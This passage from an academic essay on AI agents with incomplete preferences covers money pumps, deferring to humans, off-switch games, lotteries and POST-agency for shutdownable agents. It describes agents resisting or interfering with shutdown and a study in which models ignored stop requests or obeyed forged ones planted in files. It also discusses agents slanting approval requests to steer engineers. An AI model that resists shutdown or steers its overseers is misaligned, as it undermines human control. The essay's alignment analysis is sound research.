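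The difference comes from the small-improvement test. If A+ and B were equally good, the agent could safely toss a coin over the first swap. It would then refuse the second, because A is worse than A+ and so would also be worse than B. Danan's *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* develops the same idea from the statistician Leonard Savage's suggestion of detecting indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. An unranked pair stays unranked after such a bonus or after a loss of the same size, and the exploiter collects that loss.

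The result does not extend to every agent that selects deliberately. Levi's rule involves no randomness, but an agent that applies it to one choice at a time can still lose. Suppose the service is in restricted mode and someone proposes both a patch and a shutdown. Under the rule, the agent picks the shutdown. The patch then becomes unavailable, and someone offers a slightly worse restricted mode that scores 5.85 on both values. The agent now picks this restricted mode over the shutdown, by 5.85 to 5.8. It ends up back in restricted mode, 0.05 worse off under every weight than when it started.

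Choosing consistently across the series protects an agent. An agent that always favours the patch never leaves A+, and one that always favours the shutdown never goes back to A. The cautious rule is also safe here, because it gives each option one number, its worst total, and chooses by that number in every menu. Its drawback is that it ranks nearly every pair, including pairs that the company's values do not rank.

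### The argument that rational preferences must be complete

Some philosophers draw the stronger conclusion from money pumps that no rational agent has unranked options. Gustafsson (2022) gives the most careful version of this argument in *Money-Pump Arguments*, but he accepts that the swaps described above do not prove the conclusion. An agent that did not foresee the later offer may only have lacked information, and losing to someone who knows more is not irrational. The agent could also have stopped at B, and then the exploiter would only have exchanged one option for another.

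He also thinks an agent that knows the whole series should refuse the first swap. If it accepts, it will end with B or A. B is not better than A+ and A is worse, so swapping could leave the agent worse off but not better off. Gustafsson calls this reasoning precautionary. It blocks the simple pump, but he then builds a second pump that works because the agent is cautious.

Applied to the leak, it needs two more options. A− is a patch 0.4 worse than A+ on both values, and B− is a shutdown 0.2 worse than B on both. The agent holds A+ and knows that it will receive up to four offers, in this order:

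| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it ends with A | it goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | it ends with A− | it goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | it ends with B | it goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | it ends with B− | it keeps A+ |

If the agent refused every offer, it would keep A+. But it reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 it would be choosing between A+ and B−, which are unranked, so it might do either. At offer 3 it would accept B, because refusing could leave it with B−, which is worse, and could not give it anything better than B. At offer 2 it would be choosing between A− and B, which are also unranked, so again it might do either. At offer 1 it accepts A, because refusing could leave it with A−, which is worse, and could not give it anything better than A. It ends up 0.2 worse off than if it had refused every offer.

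The precautionary rule requires each step, so this pump forces the loss, whereas the earlier one only made it possible. A short-sighted agent would refuse the first offer because it would compare A with A+ and see that A is worse. The careful agent loses because it looks ahead and does not trust its own later choices.

The agent treats offer 4 as a risk because it does not know how it will choose between two unranked options, but a program may well know this. If its code tells it to keep what it has when nothing better is available, it can predict that it would refuse B− and keep A+, so it can safely go on to offer 4. The same rule then makes it refuse the other three offers.

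Gustafsson anticipates this reply. His argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. He starts from the claim that giving up A+ and then taking A is an irrational sequence. If a sequence is irrational and the agent's preferences are not at fault, at least one choice in it must be irrational. The second choice can't be, because by then the agent is only choosing between A and B, which are unranked. So the first choice is irrational, whatever the agent does next, because later events can't change whether a choice was rational when the agent made it.

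The argument's crucial premise, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Under this premise, the second choice is not irrational. Once A+ is no longer available, he says, it is a sunk cost and should not count for or against A. He agrees that the argument fails if an agent's tie-breaking rule can make the second choice irrational, but he regards that as giving up separability, and he rejects plans that bind later choices in this way.

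For an agent with unranked options, separability is the premise to reject. The usual objection to counting sunk costs is that doing so leads people to choose something worse than they could now have. Here the past only decides between A and B, and the agent's values permit either. If the agent keeps B because it once held A+, it gives up nothing that its values rank above B. But if separability is false, an observer who sees only the current offers can't always tell what the agent should do, which makes the agent somewhat less predictable.

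A designer could also accept the whole argument and still build the agent. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational everywhere if they force an irrational choice in any possible situation, however unlikely. He says he is not trying to show that such preferences have bad effects. A company would want to know how often anyone could arrange the four offers, and what it would lose by imposing a ranking it does not believe in.

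Completeness need not be an impossible demand, however. Gustafsson compares an agent with complete preferences to a calculator, which can work out any sum on request without storing a list of sums. An agent with w fixed at 0.5 could likewise rank any two options, but the difficulty in the leak case is that the company never chose 0.5.

### Rules that take the past into account

One defence, associated with the economist Michael Mandler, is for the agent to keep what it has unless it is offered something better. An agent with A+ refuses B, and an agent with B refuses A. Since every swap it makes is an improvement, it can never end up worse off than it started. It doesn't need to foresee later offers or remember earlier ones.

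The agent's choices may look irrational to an observer, who would see it keep A when the alternative is B, and keep B when the alternative is A+, but never choose A over A+. Evren credits Mandler with observing that indecision can produce such intransitive choices. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) models such an agent with two relations. The first contains the comparisons the agent finds easy, and it is transitive but may have gaps. The second records what the agent chooses from each pair, and it is complete but may not be transitive. Wherever the first relation ranks a pair, the second must rank it the same way. An agent that always chooses something may therefore still have gaps in its ranking.

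The status quo defence can miss gains. Suppose the agent holds A and is offered B, which it knows it could later swap for A+. If it considers only the first offer, it will refuse because B is not better than A, and it will never reach A+. John Wentworth and David Lorell used the behaviour of such agents to argue that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, meaning courses of action that are worse than another the agent could have taken. In a discussion of his article *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen replies that they assume an agent that looks one step ahead and leaves its default only for something it prefers. An agent that compares whole plans would see that accepting B lets it get A+ later.

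Another defence is to keep a record and never accept anything worse than an option given up earlier. An agent with this rule may swap A+ for B, but it will then refuse A, because it remembers A+. It can accept unranked offers that the status quo rule would refuse, and it does not need to foresee the series. But if a restart erases its memory, the agent could again be led from A+ through B to A. Someone who can add a false entry, for instance that a better patch was available last week, can also make the agent refuse a patch it should consider. The record should contain only options that the agent really could have taken.

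Petersen combines planning and memory in a rule he calls dynamic strong maximality. At each choice, the agent lists the plans still open to it and drops any plan that is worse than another. From the rest, it picks any plan that was not worse than another at an earlier point. An agent that holds A+ and foresees both swaps has three plans: keep A+, swap once and stay with B, or swap twice and finish with A. The third is worse than the first under every weight, so the agent drops it. If the agent then swaps to B, the rule still excludes A, although A+ is no longer available.

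In Gustafsson's series of four offers, the possible results are A+, A, A−, B and B−. Only A+ and B are undominated, so the agent aims for one of them and never accepts A. It avoids the dominated results by rejecting separability, which means that what it may do at a later offer depends partly on what it could have had earlier.

Petersen wants agents to avoid both forced losses and losses that their preferences merely permit. He proves that his rule achieves this when the agent knows the whole series. The proof extends to uncertain outcomes as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. He removes that condition for agents that reason backwards from the end. When such an agent reaches an unranked pair, it works through the problem once for each option it might choose there, then compares the solutions. Even with this procedure, an agent that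 uses ordinary maximality can still miss a better result.

The proofs cover series that the agent knows about or has at least assigned probabilities to. Petersen extends the rule to offers the agent had never considered, saying that it should not choose an option if it knows it could have had a better one before. This is close to the simple record of past options. The agent can't always follow this rule, because every remaining option may be worse than something it gave up before it knew what would be offered later. Agents with complete preferences have the same problem.

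### Whether the gaps in the ranking survive

If an agent's past choices restrict what it may do next, it might behave as though it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling. For example, after the agent swaps A+ for B, the rule makes it keep B when A becomes available. The agent still doesn't rank A against B, but an observer could conclude that it prefers B.

Trammelling matters most when designers created the gap deliberately. Elliott Thornley has proposed making AI agents that lack a preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they have no motive to spend resources influencing the shutdown button. If repeated choices turned that gap into a preference, the agents might start to interfere with the button.

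Wentworth objects that Petersen's rule moves all the trammelling to the start. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans, then behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. For the shutdown problem, he says, the agent's actual behaviour matters, and it helps little that the agent might have picked a different plan.

Petersen replies that a choice among acceptable plans does not reveal a preference for the one chosen. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but it does not prefer hay to water. If it faced the same choice again, it might walk to the water.

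Petersen also has a more exact argument, which the leak can illustrate. Suppose an agent choosing from A+, A and B never takes A but may take either of the others. A complete ranking could explain this if A+ and B were equally good. Now suppose the agent chooses from A+, B and B+, which is B with 0.2 added to both scores. The complete ranking predicts B+ every time, but A+ still beats B+ near w = 0.6, so the agent may choose A+. An incomplete ranking predicts the behaviour in both menus.

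This answers the claim that the agent has acquired a complete ranking. It does not fully answer Wentworth, who is concerned with how the agent behaves after it has picked a plan. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and Thornley's proposal adds further requirements for this. In the leak, the company may welcome the behaviour Wentworth describes, because an agent that sticks to its plan for the night is easier to predict than one that reconsiders at every request.

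Petersen also proves limits on trammelling. If surprises add new choices but no new options, trammelling does not occur. If new options do appear, at least as many options remain open as there are "comparability classes". These are groups of options, and two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same group.

The options in the leak example do not divide into such groups. The poor patch is worse than both A and B, so it would have to be in the same group as each of them, but A and B are not comparable. Petersen's count therefore does not apply to an agent with a range of weights like this one. A narrower result of his still applies. His rule leaves the choice open when the available options are all unranked against one another and no option the agent has known about is better than any of them.

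A commenter on Petersen's article raised a harder case. The agent chooses between A and B, and knows that if it takes B it can later exchange it for A+. Keeping A is worse than making that exchange, so the rule requires the agent to take B first. Petersen points out that the agent may then either keep B or exchange it for A+. But it still has to take B first, even though A and B are unranked. Someone who wants the service shut down tonight could therefore promise the agent a better patch tomorrow. If the agent believes the promise, it will shut the service down, even if the patch never arrives.

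## Handing the choice to a human

In the leak example, after ruling options out, the agent is left with patching (A), shutting down (B) and perhaps restricted mode (D). Its values don't favour any one of them, but an engineer is on call and the agent could wake her. Before it does, its designers should know what her answer would add. She may be no better at ranking the options than the agent is, and the data will keep leaking while she reads the message.

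### Chang's proposal

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make choices for people. Algorithms already select the news we read and decide who gets a mortgage, and she doubts that any government could confine machines to an advisory role, so she asks how to make them safe. The usual answer is to put a human "in the loop". This can mean that only a person can launch a weapon, or that a person can abort what the machine has decided. It can also mean that a person sets the weights in a decision, or gives answers that teach an uncertain machine what people want.

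In Chang's narrower version, the machine makes the easy choices itself but must recognise when two options are on a par. It should then "halt its processing and await human input", as Wang quotes her.

Chang's argument depends on when it is acceptable to flip a coin. If the options are uncertain, incomparable or vague, she thinks nothing in the relation between them forbids it. If they are on a par, she thinks flipping a coin is never permissible on that basis, so someone has to decide. Her claim about uncertainty is too permissive, because an agent that hasn't read the logs should read them before flipping a coin. Her distinction is also hard to apply, because the jury of reward models described earlier detects unranked pairs without showing which theory explains them. Since the agent can't pick out the cases of parity, a builder who follows Chang would have to make it hand every unranked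 choice to a human.

Chang thinks the machine cannot decide because the choice calls for a commitment, an act of will that gives a person a new reason for one option. In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she compares a machine that ranks such options for us to well-meaning parents who pick our career and our spouse. Their choices need not be bad, but we become the person they wanted. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which she argued that even a machine that correctly predicts how we would commit does not replace the commitment, and that without that commitment our values and the machine's will diverge.

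This argument is persuasive for careers and marriages, but less so for a server leaking data at three in the morning, when a correct prediction would save the engineer a phone call and reduce the customers' exposure. However, nobody at the company would have decided how to treat its customers' data, which matters more if the same decision will govern many later leaks.

Chang also says that people can drift in a hard choice, picking an option without committing to it. An engineer who mumbles "patch it" and goes back to sleep has drifted. By Chang's standard, the engineer's answer is little better than a coin toss, so handing the choice to a human isn't enough.

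Wang complains that Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means, doesn't explain why machines must recognise hard choices when older software never did, and offers no constructive proposal. A one-year project at Oxford, which the Faculty of Law describes in *The Parity Model*, is meant to supply such a proposal. Chang leads it with the roboticist Nick Hawes under a British government grant for AI safety, using simplified "toy" models. Its main example is recruitment. A rule-based system compares candidates on set criteria, and when two are on a par, it flags the case to the hiring committee. The committee says which values matter most, and its answer settles the case and changes the algorithm for later candidates. The team is also prototyping an app that takes people through their own hard choices and asks what they are willing to commit to. The faculty's account gives the project's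 aims and methods but no test results, so it is still unclear whether committees given such a system would commit or drift.

### When the agent asks because it is uncertain

The best-known argument for deferring to humans rests on uncertainty about what they value, not on parity. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to maximise value for a human but doesn't know exactly what she values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

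Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2 to her, and switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's move | If the action is worth +4 | If it is worth −2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Waiting is best because a rational human blocks the action exactly when it would harm her. If U is the action's value to her, the expected gain from waiting is E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0), where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot believes the action could either help or harm her. The robot has no motive to disable its off switch, since being switched off would be evidence that the action was a mistake.

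The argument works only if the human is reasonably good at judging her own interests. If she let the robot proceed at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 on average, while acting at once would be worth 1. A robot that is certain the action is worth +4 can only lose by asking someone who might refuse by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest, for example, that a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

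*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn what the human really prefers.

### When the human has no ranking either

In the off-switch game, the human acts at least roughly on a utility function that she can't write down, and her decision reveals whether U is positive or negative. In the leak, choosing A over B is worth 6w − 3, which is −0.6 at w = 0.4 and +0.6 at w = 0.6. If the engineer accepts every w in that range, her answer can't reveal the sign of U, because the sign depends on which w is used.

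In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a weaker version of the original off-switch result for a human with several competing utilities. The human first sends the robot some of her preferences, and the robot estimates her utilities from them before choosing its move. If she is rational and the robot is uncertain, no other move dominates asking her, whereas in the original result asking was the best move. Where neither asking nor acting dominates, the robot is undecided between them, so whether to hand her the choice is itself a choice between unranked options.

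They expect such a robot to ask more often in practice, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one. But if the engineer has no ranking, the agent's reasoning no longer guarantees that it will wait for her, so the designer has to make asking an explicit rule.

The outcome can be worse if the agent assumes that the engineer does have a ranking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a person forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different days. Suppose the engineer patches a service on Monday and shuts down an identical one on Thursday. An agent that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as an error. If it is also certain what that function is, it has no reason to ask her, because it expects her only to make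 mistakes, and so her genuine indecision leaves her with less control over the agent.

The agent should let the human answer "I can't rank these" and store that answer unchanged. It should also keep a range of estimates rather than a single best guess. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, a robot that kept only its best guess never deferred to the human.

Asking an engineer can be useful even if she hasn't already ranked the options. She may know something about the company's priorities that the range of weights leaves out. She may make up her mind when she sees the actual case. She also has the authority to choose for the company, which the agent may lack even if it would choose equally well.

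Principals may disagree even when each has a firm ranking. Suppose the company's privacy officer thinks w is 0.4 and its product manager thinks it is 0.6.

| Place | Privacy officer | Product manager |
|---|---|---|
| Best | B: shut down, 6.2 | A: patch, 6.4 |
| Second | D: restricted mode, 5.9 | D: restricted mode, 5.9 |
| Worst | A: patch, 5.6 | B: shut down, 5.8 |

Either of them could settle the matter at once, so the outcome depends on whom the agent calls. The company therefore has to say in advance who decides. Otherwise, an agent that chooses whom to call in effect chooses the option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a second human only as a topic for future work. If both people have to agree, restricted mode is an obvious compromise because it is each person's second choice. That is a good reason to show it to them, even though no weighting makes it the best option.

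Disagreement also gives people a motive to misstate their views. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a single human does best by being honest, because the robot is trying to maximise her payoff. But suppose the agent averages the weights of two principals. If both are honest, the average is 0.5 and the patch ties with the shutdown. If the privacy officer claims a weight of 0.2, the average falls to 0.4 and the agent shuts the service down.

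### What asking is worth

The agent can estimate the value of calling the engineer. Suppose it expects that, after thinking about it, she will settle on w = 0.4 or w = 0.6 with equal probability. At 0.4 she will shut the service down, for a score of 6.2, and at 0.6 she will patch it, for 6.4. Judged by the weight she settles on, asking yields 6.3 on average, while acting at once yields 6.0 for either A or B and 5.9 for D. The call gains 0.3, so it is worth making as long as the delay lowers the score by less than that.

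These probabilities are a forecast of her decision, not the odds that 0.4 or 0.6 is the correct weight. On most of the accounts described earlier, there is no correct weight. The gain also depends on her settling on a weight. If she remains undecided and names an option at random, there is no later weight to judge her choice an improvement by.

The better the agent can predict the engineer's answer, the less it gains by calling her. If it thinks she will settle on 0.6 with probability p and on 0.4 otherwise, asking gains 0.6 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. At even odds this is 0.3, but if the agent can predict her answer nine times out of ten, it is only 0.06. By this calculation, an agent that knows its engineer well should stop calling her. Chang would object that a forecast is not a decision, and the calculation does omit any value to the company in having a person decide. A company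 that cares about this should add it to the agent's instructions, because the scores don't include it.

The loss from delay is easier to estimate. If an answer is worth 0.3 and each minute of leaking loses 0.02, the agent can wait up to 15 minutes for an answer that is certain to come. But the person it calls may not pick up the phone. If she answers within ten minutes only half the time, the expected gain falls to 0.15 while the wait can lose 0.2, so the agent should not assume that waiting the full ten minutes is worthwhile.

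Benavoli and colleagues found that a robot that is certain what the human wants never asks her if there is any penalty for communicating, even if she is perfectly rational. They conclude that people who value supervising the robot should not penalise it for sending messages. For example, a company that marks its agent down for every night-time call would teach it not to call.

Even when requests take no effort to send, people who receive many of them may begin to approve them without reading (approval fatigue). They may also accept a suggestion because a machine made it (automation bias). Suppose a share q of answers approves whichever of A and B is listed first. Those answers are worth 6.0 on average, the same as acting at once, so the gain from asking falls to (1 − q) × 0.3. If half the answers are of this kind, the gain is 0.15. If the delay from asking reduces the value by 0.1, asking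 is worse than acting at once when q exceeds two thirds.

Because of fatigue, each request can reduce the value of the others. Suppose q rises by 0.05 with every request the agent sends in a night. Ten requests then bring q to 0.5 and, if that rate applies to all of them, gain 1.5 in total before accounting for delay. Twenty requests bring q to 1 and gain nothing. The agent therefore can't judge each request as if it were the only one, and should save its requests for the choices where the most is at stake.

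A high approval rate may mean that people have stopped reading the requests, or that the agent is proposing sensible things. The company can check by listing A and B in random order and counting how often people choose the first option. If a fraction q of answers pick the first option without reading, and careful answers divide evenly between A and B, the first option should be chosen (1 + q)/2 of the time. If it is chosen 80% of the time, q is about 0.6, and the company should cut the number of requests before relying on the answers.

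An agent also has to notice that a question is open. The models that Hosseini and colleagues tested often missed open questions and sometimes treated settled ones as open. An agent told to "ask when unsure" may therefore ask too rarely or too often. A rule based on the jury's result, such as asking when the reward models disagree and more than a set amount is at stake, would be easier to check.

### What to put in the request

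In the off-switch game, the human sees one proposal and can allow it or stop it. One proposal is not enough when the agent can't rank its options. Suppose the agent proposes the poor patch from earlier, and the engineer's only alternative is to leave the leak alone. She will approve the patch because it is better than doing nothing, but she won't learn that shutting down is better than the patch at every admissible weight.

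Benavoli and colleagues describe a selection rule that would encourage this, the "corporate" strategy, in which the robot proposes whatever the human is most likely to accept. If the robot knows her utility and she is rational, it may propose anything better than the status quo, not just the best option. They note that the rule leads to many messages, and that firms charging by use profit from frequent exchanges. Developers who reward an agent for getting its proposals approved may unintentionally produce the same behaviour.

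A better request lists every undominated option and says what each one sacrifices.

| Option | What it gives up | When it comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A: patch while running | 3 points of privacy compared with B | Service counts for more than half |
| B: shut down | 3 points of service compared with A | Privacy counts for more than half |
| D: restricted mode | 2.1 points of service compared with A, and 1.1 of privacy compared with B | Never best, but second at both ends of the range |

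The agent should give the engineer the quantities that the points stand for, such as the number of records likely to leak and the length of the outage. It should also explain in one line why it has ruled out doing nothing, so she can object if the reason is wrong.

The agent's request should not contain a hidden recommendation, such as a preselected button. A summary figure can have the same effect. If the agent shows only each option's worst total, restricted mode looks best, at 5.9. If it shows only the best totals, the patch looks best, at 6.4. Both figures are accurate, but either one alone steers the human towards an option that the company's values do not favour. It is safer to show both totals for each option, or none.

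The person choosing needs to be able to answer "undecided". In its first message, the agent should give her a deadline and tell her what it will do if she doesn't answer by then. While it waits, it should take only steps it can undo.

The reply has to come from the right person, and the agent has to obey it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent stop requests to seven recent models mid-task and gave them a way to verify the sender. The models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the setting. Without a way to verify the sender, some also obeyed forged requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted in files it was reading. The study tested orders to stop rather than answers to an agent's question, but an agent that can't tell a real order from a planted one is unlikely to be better at spotting a forged answer such as "the engineer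 says patch it".

### How to record the answer

Chang wants the human's decision to shape what the machine does later, but the agent may read too much into it. Suppose the engineer chooses to shut the service down. An agent that treats this as a measurement of her weight will infer that w is at most 0.5 and cut its range to 0.4–0.5. In that range, shutting down always beats restricted mode, and it beats patching except at 0.5, where they tie. At the next leak with the same scores, the agent will shut the service down without asking, based on one answer the engineer gave half asleep.

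The agent should therefore ask whether the answer covers only tonight or all leaks of this kind, and change its range only in the second case. It should record the options it showed, their order, who answered, her reason, and how far she meant the answer to apply. If she said "undecided, so just patch it", the agent should record both parts. Otherwise a later reader, or a model trained on the log, will infer a preference she never had.

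The record also protects against the money pump. Suppose one engineer approves a switch from the better patch, A+, to shutting down, and an engineer on the next shift approves a switch from shutting down to the original patch, A. Human approval does not prevent this loss if each person sees only the latest offer, so the request has to mention the options the agent has already given up.

This also means that deferring makes an agent only partly predictable. The company can predict that the agent will ask, but what happens to customers' data depends on who is on call, so customers can't predict it unless earlier answers guide later ones. Handing over the choice also doesn't settle who is responsible, since the blame may fall on an engineer who had little real control over it.

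### How a request can steer the person who answers

A person who has no ranking of the options is easier to steer than one who has decided, and under Chang's proposal the agent gives her exactly the choices on which she may have no ranking. The agent can truthfully tell her either that patching "keeps the service available to every customer" or that it "leaves private records exposed until the fix is in". If it mentions only the benefit of one option and only the drawback of the other, it has largely made the choice for her.

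Adding an option can have a similar effect. In Ok, Ortoleva and Riella's model, an undecided person leans towards whichever option plainly beats a third. An agent could therefore make A look more attractive, without changing A or B, by also listing a patch slightly worse than A. Limiting the list to undominated options removes this decoy. It doesn't help if the agent leaves restricted mode off the list, so the engineer should be able to ask what else the agent considered.

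An agent can slant its request toward one option without having aims of its own. A developer may have rewarded it for quick approvals, or its training data may contain more enthusiastic descriptions of patches than of shutdowns. The company can check for this by having a second system write the request from the same scores, or by giving different engineers different wordings of the same past case to see whether the wording affects their choices.

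An outsider can use the same methods through the agent. A supplier who wants the service kept running could send the agent a glowing account of the patch and hope that it copies the wording into its message. He could time the question to arrive a few minutes before the deadline, so that the fallback takes effect. Or he could flood the agent with trivial choices until the engineer approves everything, after which he only needs to influence which option comes first. The company can limit how many requests any one outside party can trigger, have the agent write its descriptions from its own data, and have it clearly mark anything that came from someone with an interest in the answer.

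### When there is no time to ask

Wang's main objection to handing choices to a human is that people often build agents so that they no longer have to make those choices. Besides self-driving cars, he thinks this is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. Handing choices to a human suits agents that don't have to choose very quickly or very often.

The objection holds for asking in the moment, but a company can often ask earlier. The liver study, for example, left policymakers to choose among allocation policies, any of which could then rank the candidates for each organ without further questions. The company with the leaking service could likewise meet before a leak occurs and decide how to treat leaks of personal data in general. Taking time to decide would then do no harm, and nobody would have to be woken. If the decision is worth 0.3 for each leak and the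 company has ten leaks a year, an hour's discussion gains as much in a year as ten successful phone calls.

A decision made in advance can't account for details that nobody foresaw. If the people at the meeting were thinking of e-mail addresses and the next leak involves medical records, the agent has to judge whether the policy still applies. The policy may also permit both options, or the engineer may reply within a minute that she can't rank them either. The agent then still has to choose, without help.

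## Choosing at random

When nobody can answer in time, the agent can choose at random. In the leak, it could patch (A) if a coin lands heads and shut the service down (B) if it lands tails. This method produces a choice in every case, but philosophers disagree about whether it is acceptable when the options aren't equally good.

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. People choose when they have a reason to take one option rather than another. They pick when they are indifferent between the options and take one anyway, as a shopper does with identical tins of soup. The leak case is somewhat different, because the agent has weighty and different reasons for patching and for shutting down. But if neither set of reasons outweighs the other, no reason explains why the agent took one option rather than the other, and in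 that respect it has picked.

### The case for a lottery

A fair draw keeps an agent from creating a policy by accident. If the agent instead takes, for example, the first option on its list, and the list always puts patches first, it will patch every time. After a thousand leaks, the company will in effect have a policy of putting service before privacy, although nobody adopted it.

A draw is also fast, so it suits leaks where waiting for the engineer would lose more than her answer could gain.

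John Broome's article *Fairness* (1990) gives a moral argument for lotteries. A person has a claim to a good when we owe it to them, and fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one donated liver, one of them will get nothing. A lottery gives each an equal chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the liver. He thinks a lottery can also be right when the claims are only roughly equal.

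This argument applies to the leak only if different people stand to lose from each option. Suppose a hospital depends on the service, while the leaking records belong to other customers. Both have claims, and tossing a coin gives each claim a chance of being met. But if the claims are unranked rather than equal, the chances can't be set in proportion to their strength. Even odds are then a convention, though an easy one to defend, because no customer gets a smaller chance than another.

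Over many similar decisions, randomising also helps by adding variety. If shutting down a service turns out to corrupt a database, the company has done it in only about half the cases. The company can also compare how patched and stopped services fared, because the choice between the two didn't depend on the leak.

The agent still has to choose the odds. With a fair coin, the average total is 5.9 at w = 0.4 and 6.1 at w = 0.6. The lottery described earlier, which patches one time in three, gives 6.0 at every weight. Neither lottery is better across the whole range of weights, so the agent's values don't rank the lotteries either. The fair coin gives claimants equal chances, while the one-third lottery is the more cautious choice.

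### Whether a coin may settle a hard choice

Chang's rule against tossing a coin between options on a par applies only to tossing on intrinsic grounds, meaning because of how the options relate to each other. It doesn't cover extrinsic grounds, such as saving time. An agent would break the rule if it tossed a coin merely because neither option was better, but not if it did so because data were leaking while it waited.

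She allows a coin flip in each of the other cases, for a different reason in each. Choosing under uncertainty is like choosing between two black boxes. Incomparable options lie outside the scope of rational choice. If the difficulty comes from a vague concept, the chooser may arbitrarily make the concept more precise.

We can test the claim by keeping parity fixed and lowering the stakes. Tossing a coin between Chang's lemon sorbet and apple pie seems harmless. Chang could reply that the justification here is extrinsic, since dessert isn't worth much thought. This is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, because nearly every harmless coin toss has a similar justification.

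If Raz is right and the options facing Sartre's student are strictly incomparable, Chang's rule allows him to toss a coin between staying with his mother and going to war. Yet the toss seems just as inappropriate as it would if the options were on a par. Chang would take this as evidence that they are on a par after all. But then she is using our discomfort with the coin to identify parity, so the same discomfort can't also show that parity forbids coins. A simpler explanation for the discomfort is that the student has to live with the decision as his own, whatever relation holds between the options.

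The usual defence of tossing a coin is that either option is good enough, since neither is worse than the other and that is the standard Raz and Sen accept. Chang can answer that an acceptable result doesn't make the method acceptable. We would be shocked by a judge who tossed a coin between two defensible prison sentences, though partly because the defendant was entitled to the judge's reasons. A company can partly meet that demand by deciding in advance, for stated reasons such as fairness between customers, that certain cases go to a lottery. The company has then chosen the lottery, even though its agent only picks. Chang's objection is still mostly convincing for a choice like the student's, but much less so for a routine leak.

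### Lotteries over unranked prizes

An agent may also face lotteries that it did not set up. Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) describes a puzzle that philosophers now call opaque sweetening. In a version for the leak, an engineer has written two scripts, one that patches and one that shuts down. She tosses a coin to decide which script goes into the left-hand file and puts the other in the right-hand file. The agent can't see inside either file. She then adds a small fix to the right-hand file that raises both scores by 0.2, whichever script is there. Should the agent run the right-hand file?

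It seems obvious that it should. Each file gives an even chance of a patch or a shutdown, and the right file adds a bonus. But consider each way the coin might have landed:

| Coin | Left file | Right file | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A, the patch | B with 0.2 added to both scores | unranked |
| Tails | B, the shutdown | A with 0.2 added to both scores | unranked |

The agent knows that if it could look inside, it would not find the right file better. Why should it prefer that file now?

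Hare concludes that the agent should take the bonus. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield replied in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2014) that the agent may leave the bonus, because the left file is not worse than the option with the bonus, however the coin landed.

Hare is right if the agent's values are a range of weights and it averages totals at each weight. The left file averages 5.5 + w and the right file 5.7 + w, so the right file is better under every admissible weight. Over 100 such nights, the bonuses add up to 20 points, while the luck of which file held which script typically shifts the total by about 6 points at either end of the range and by less in between. An agent that always ran the left file would therefore almost certainly end up worse off at every weight.

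### Training agents to choose at random

One research programme trains agents to choose randomly, following the proposal mentioned earlier for agents that don't resist shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) starts from theorems showing that an agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when it is shut down. If the agent is indifferent between running for a shorter or longer time, the slightest improvement to either option makes it prefer that one.

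Thornley's condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options exactly when it would choose between them stochastically, with some probability of picking each. He notes that other theorists have such an agent stay with the status quo instead, but that some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

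In the leak case, a large enough improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it, but no improvement, however large, gives a POST-agent a preference between a short life and a long one.

Choosing between lifespans at random sounds dangerous, because the agent might also choose at random whether to obey a shutdown order. Thornley answers that real-world actions rarely fix how long the agent lives and only change the probability of each lifespan, so the deployed agent is choosing between lotteries. He proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule he calls Neutrality+. When two lotteries could produce the same set of lifespans, the agent adds up how well it expects to do given each lifespan, ignoring how probable each one is, and chooses the lottery with the higher total.

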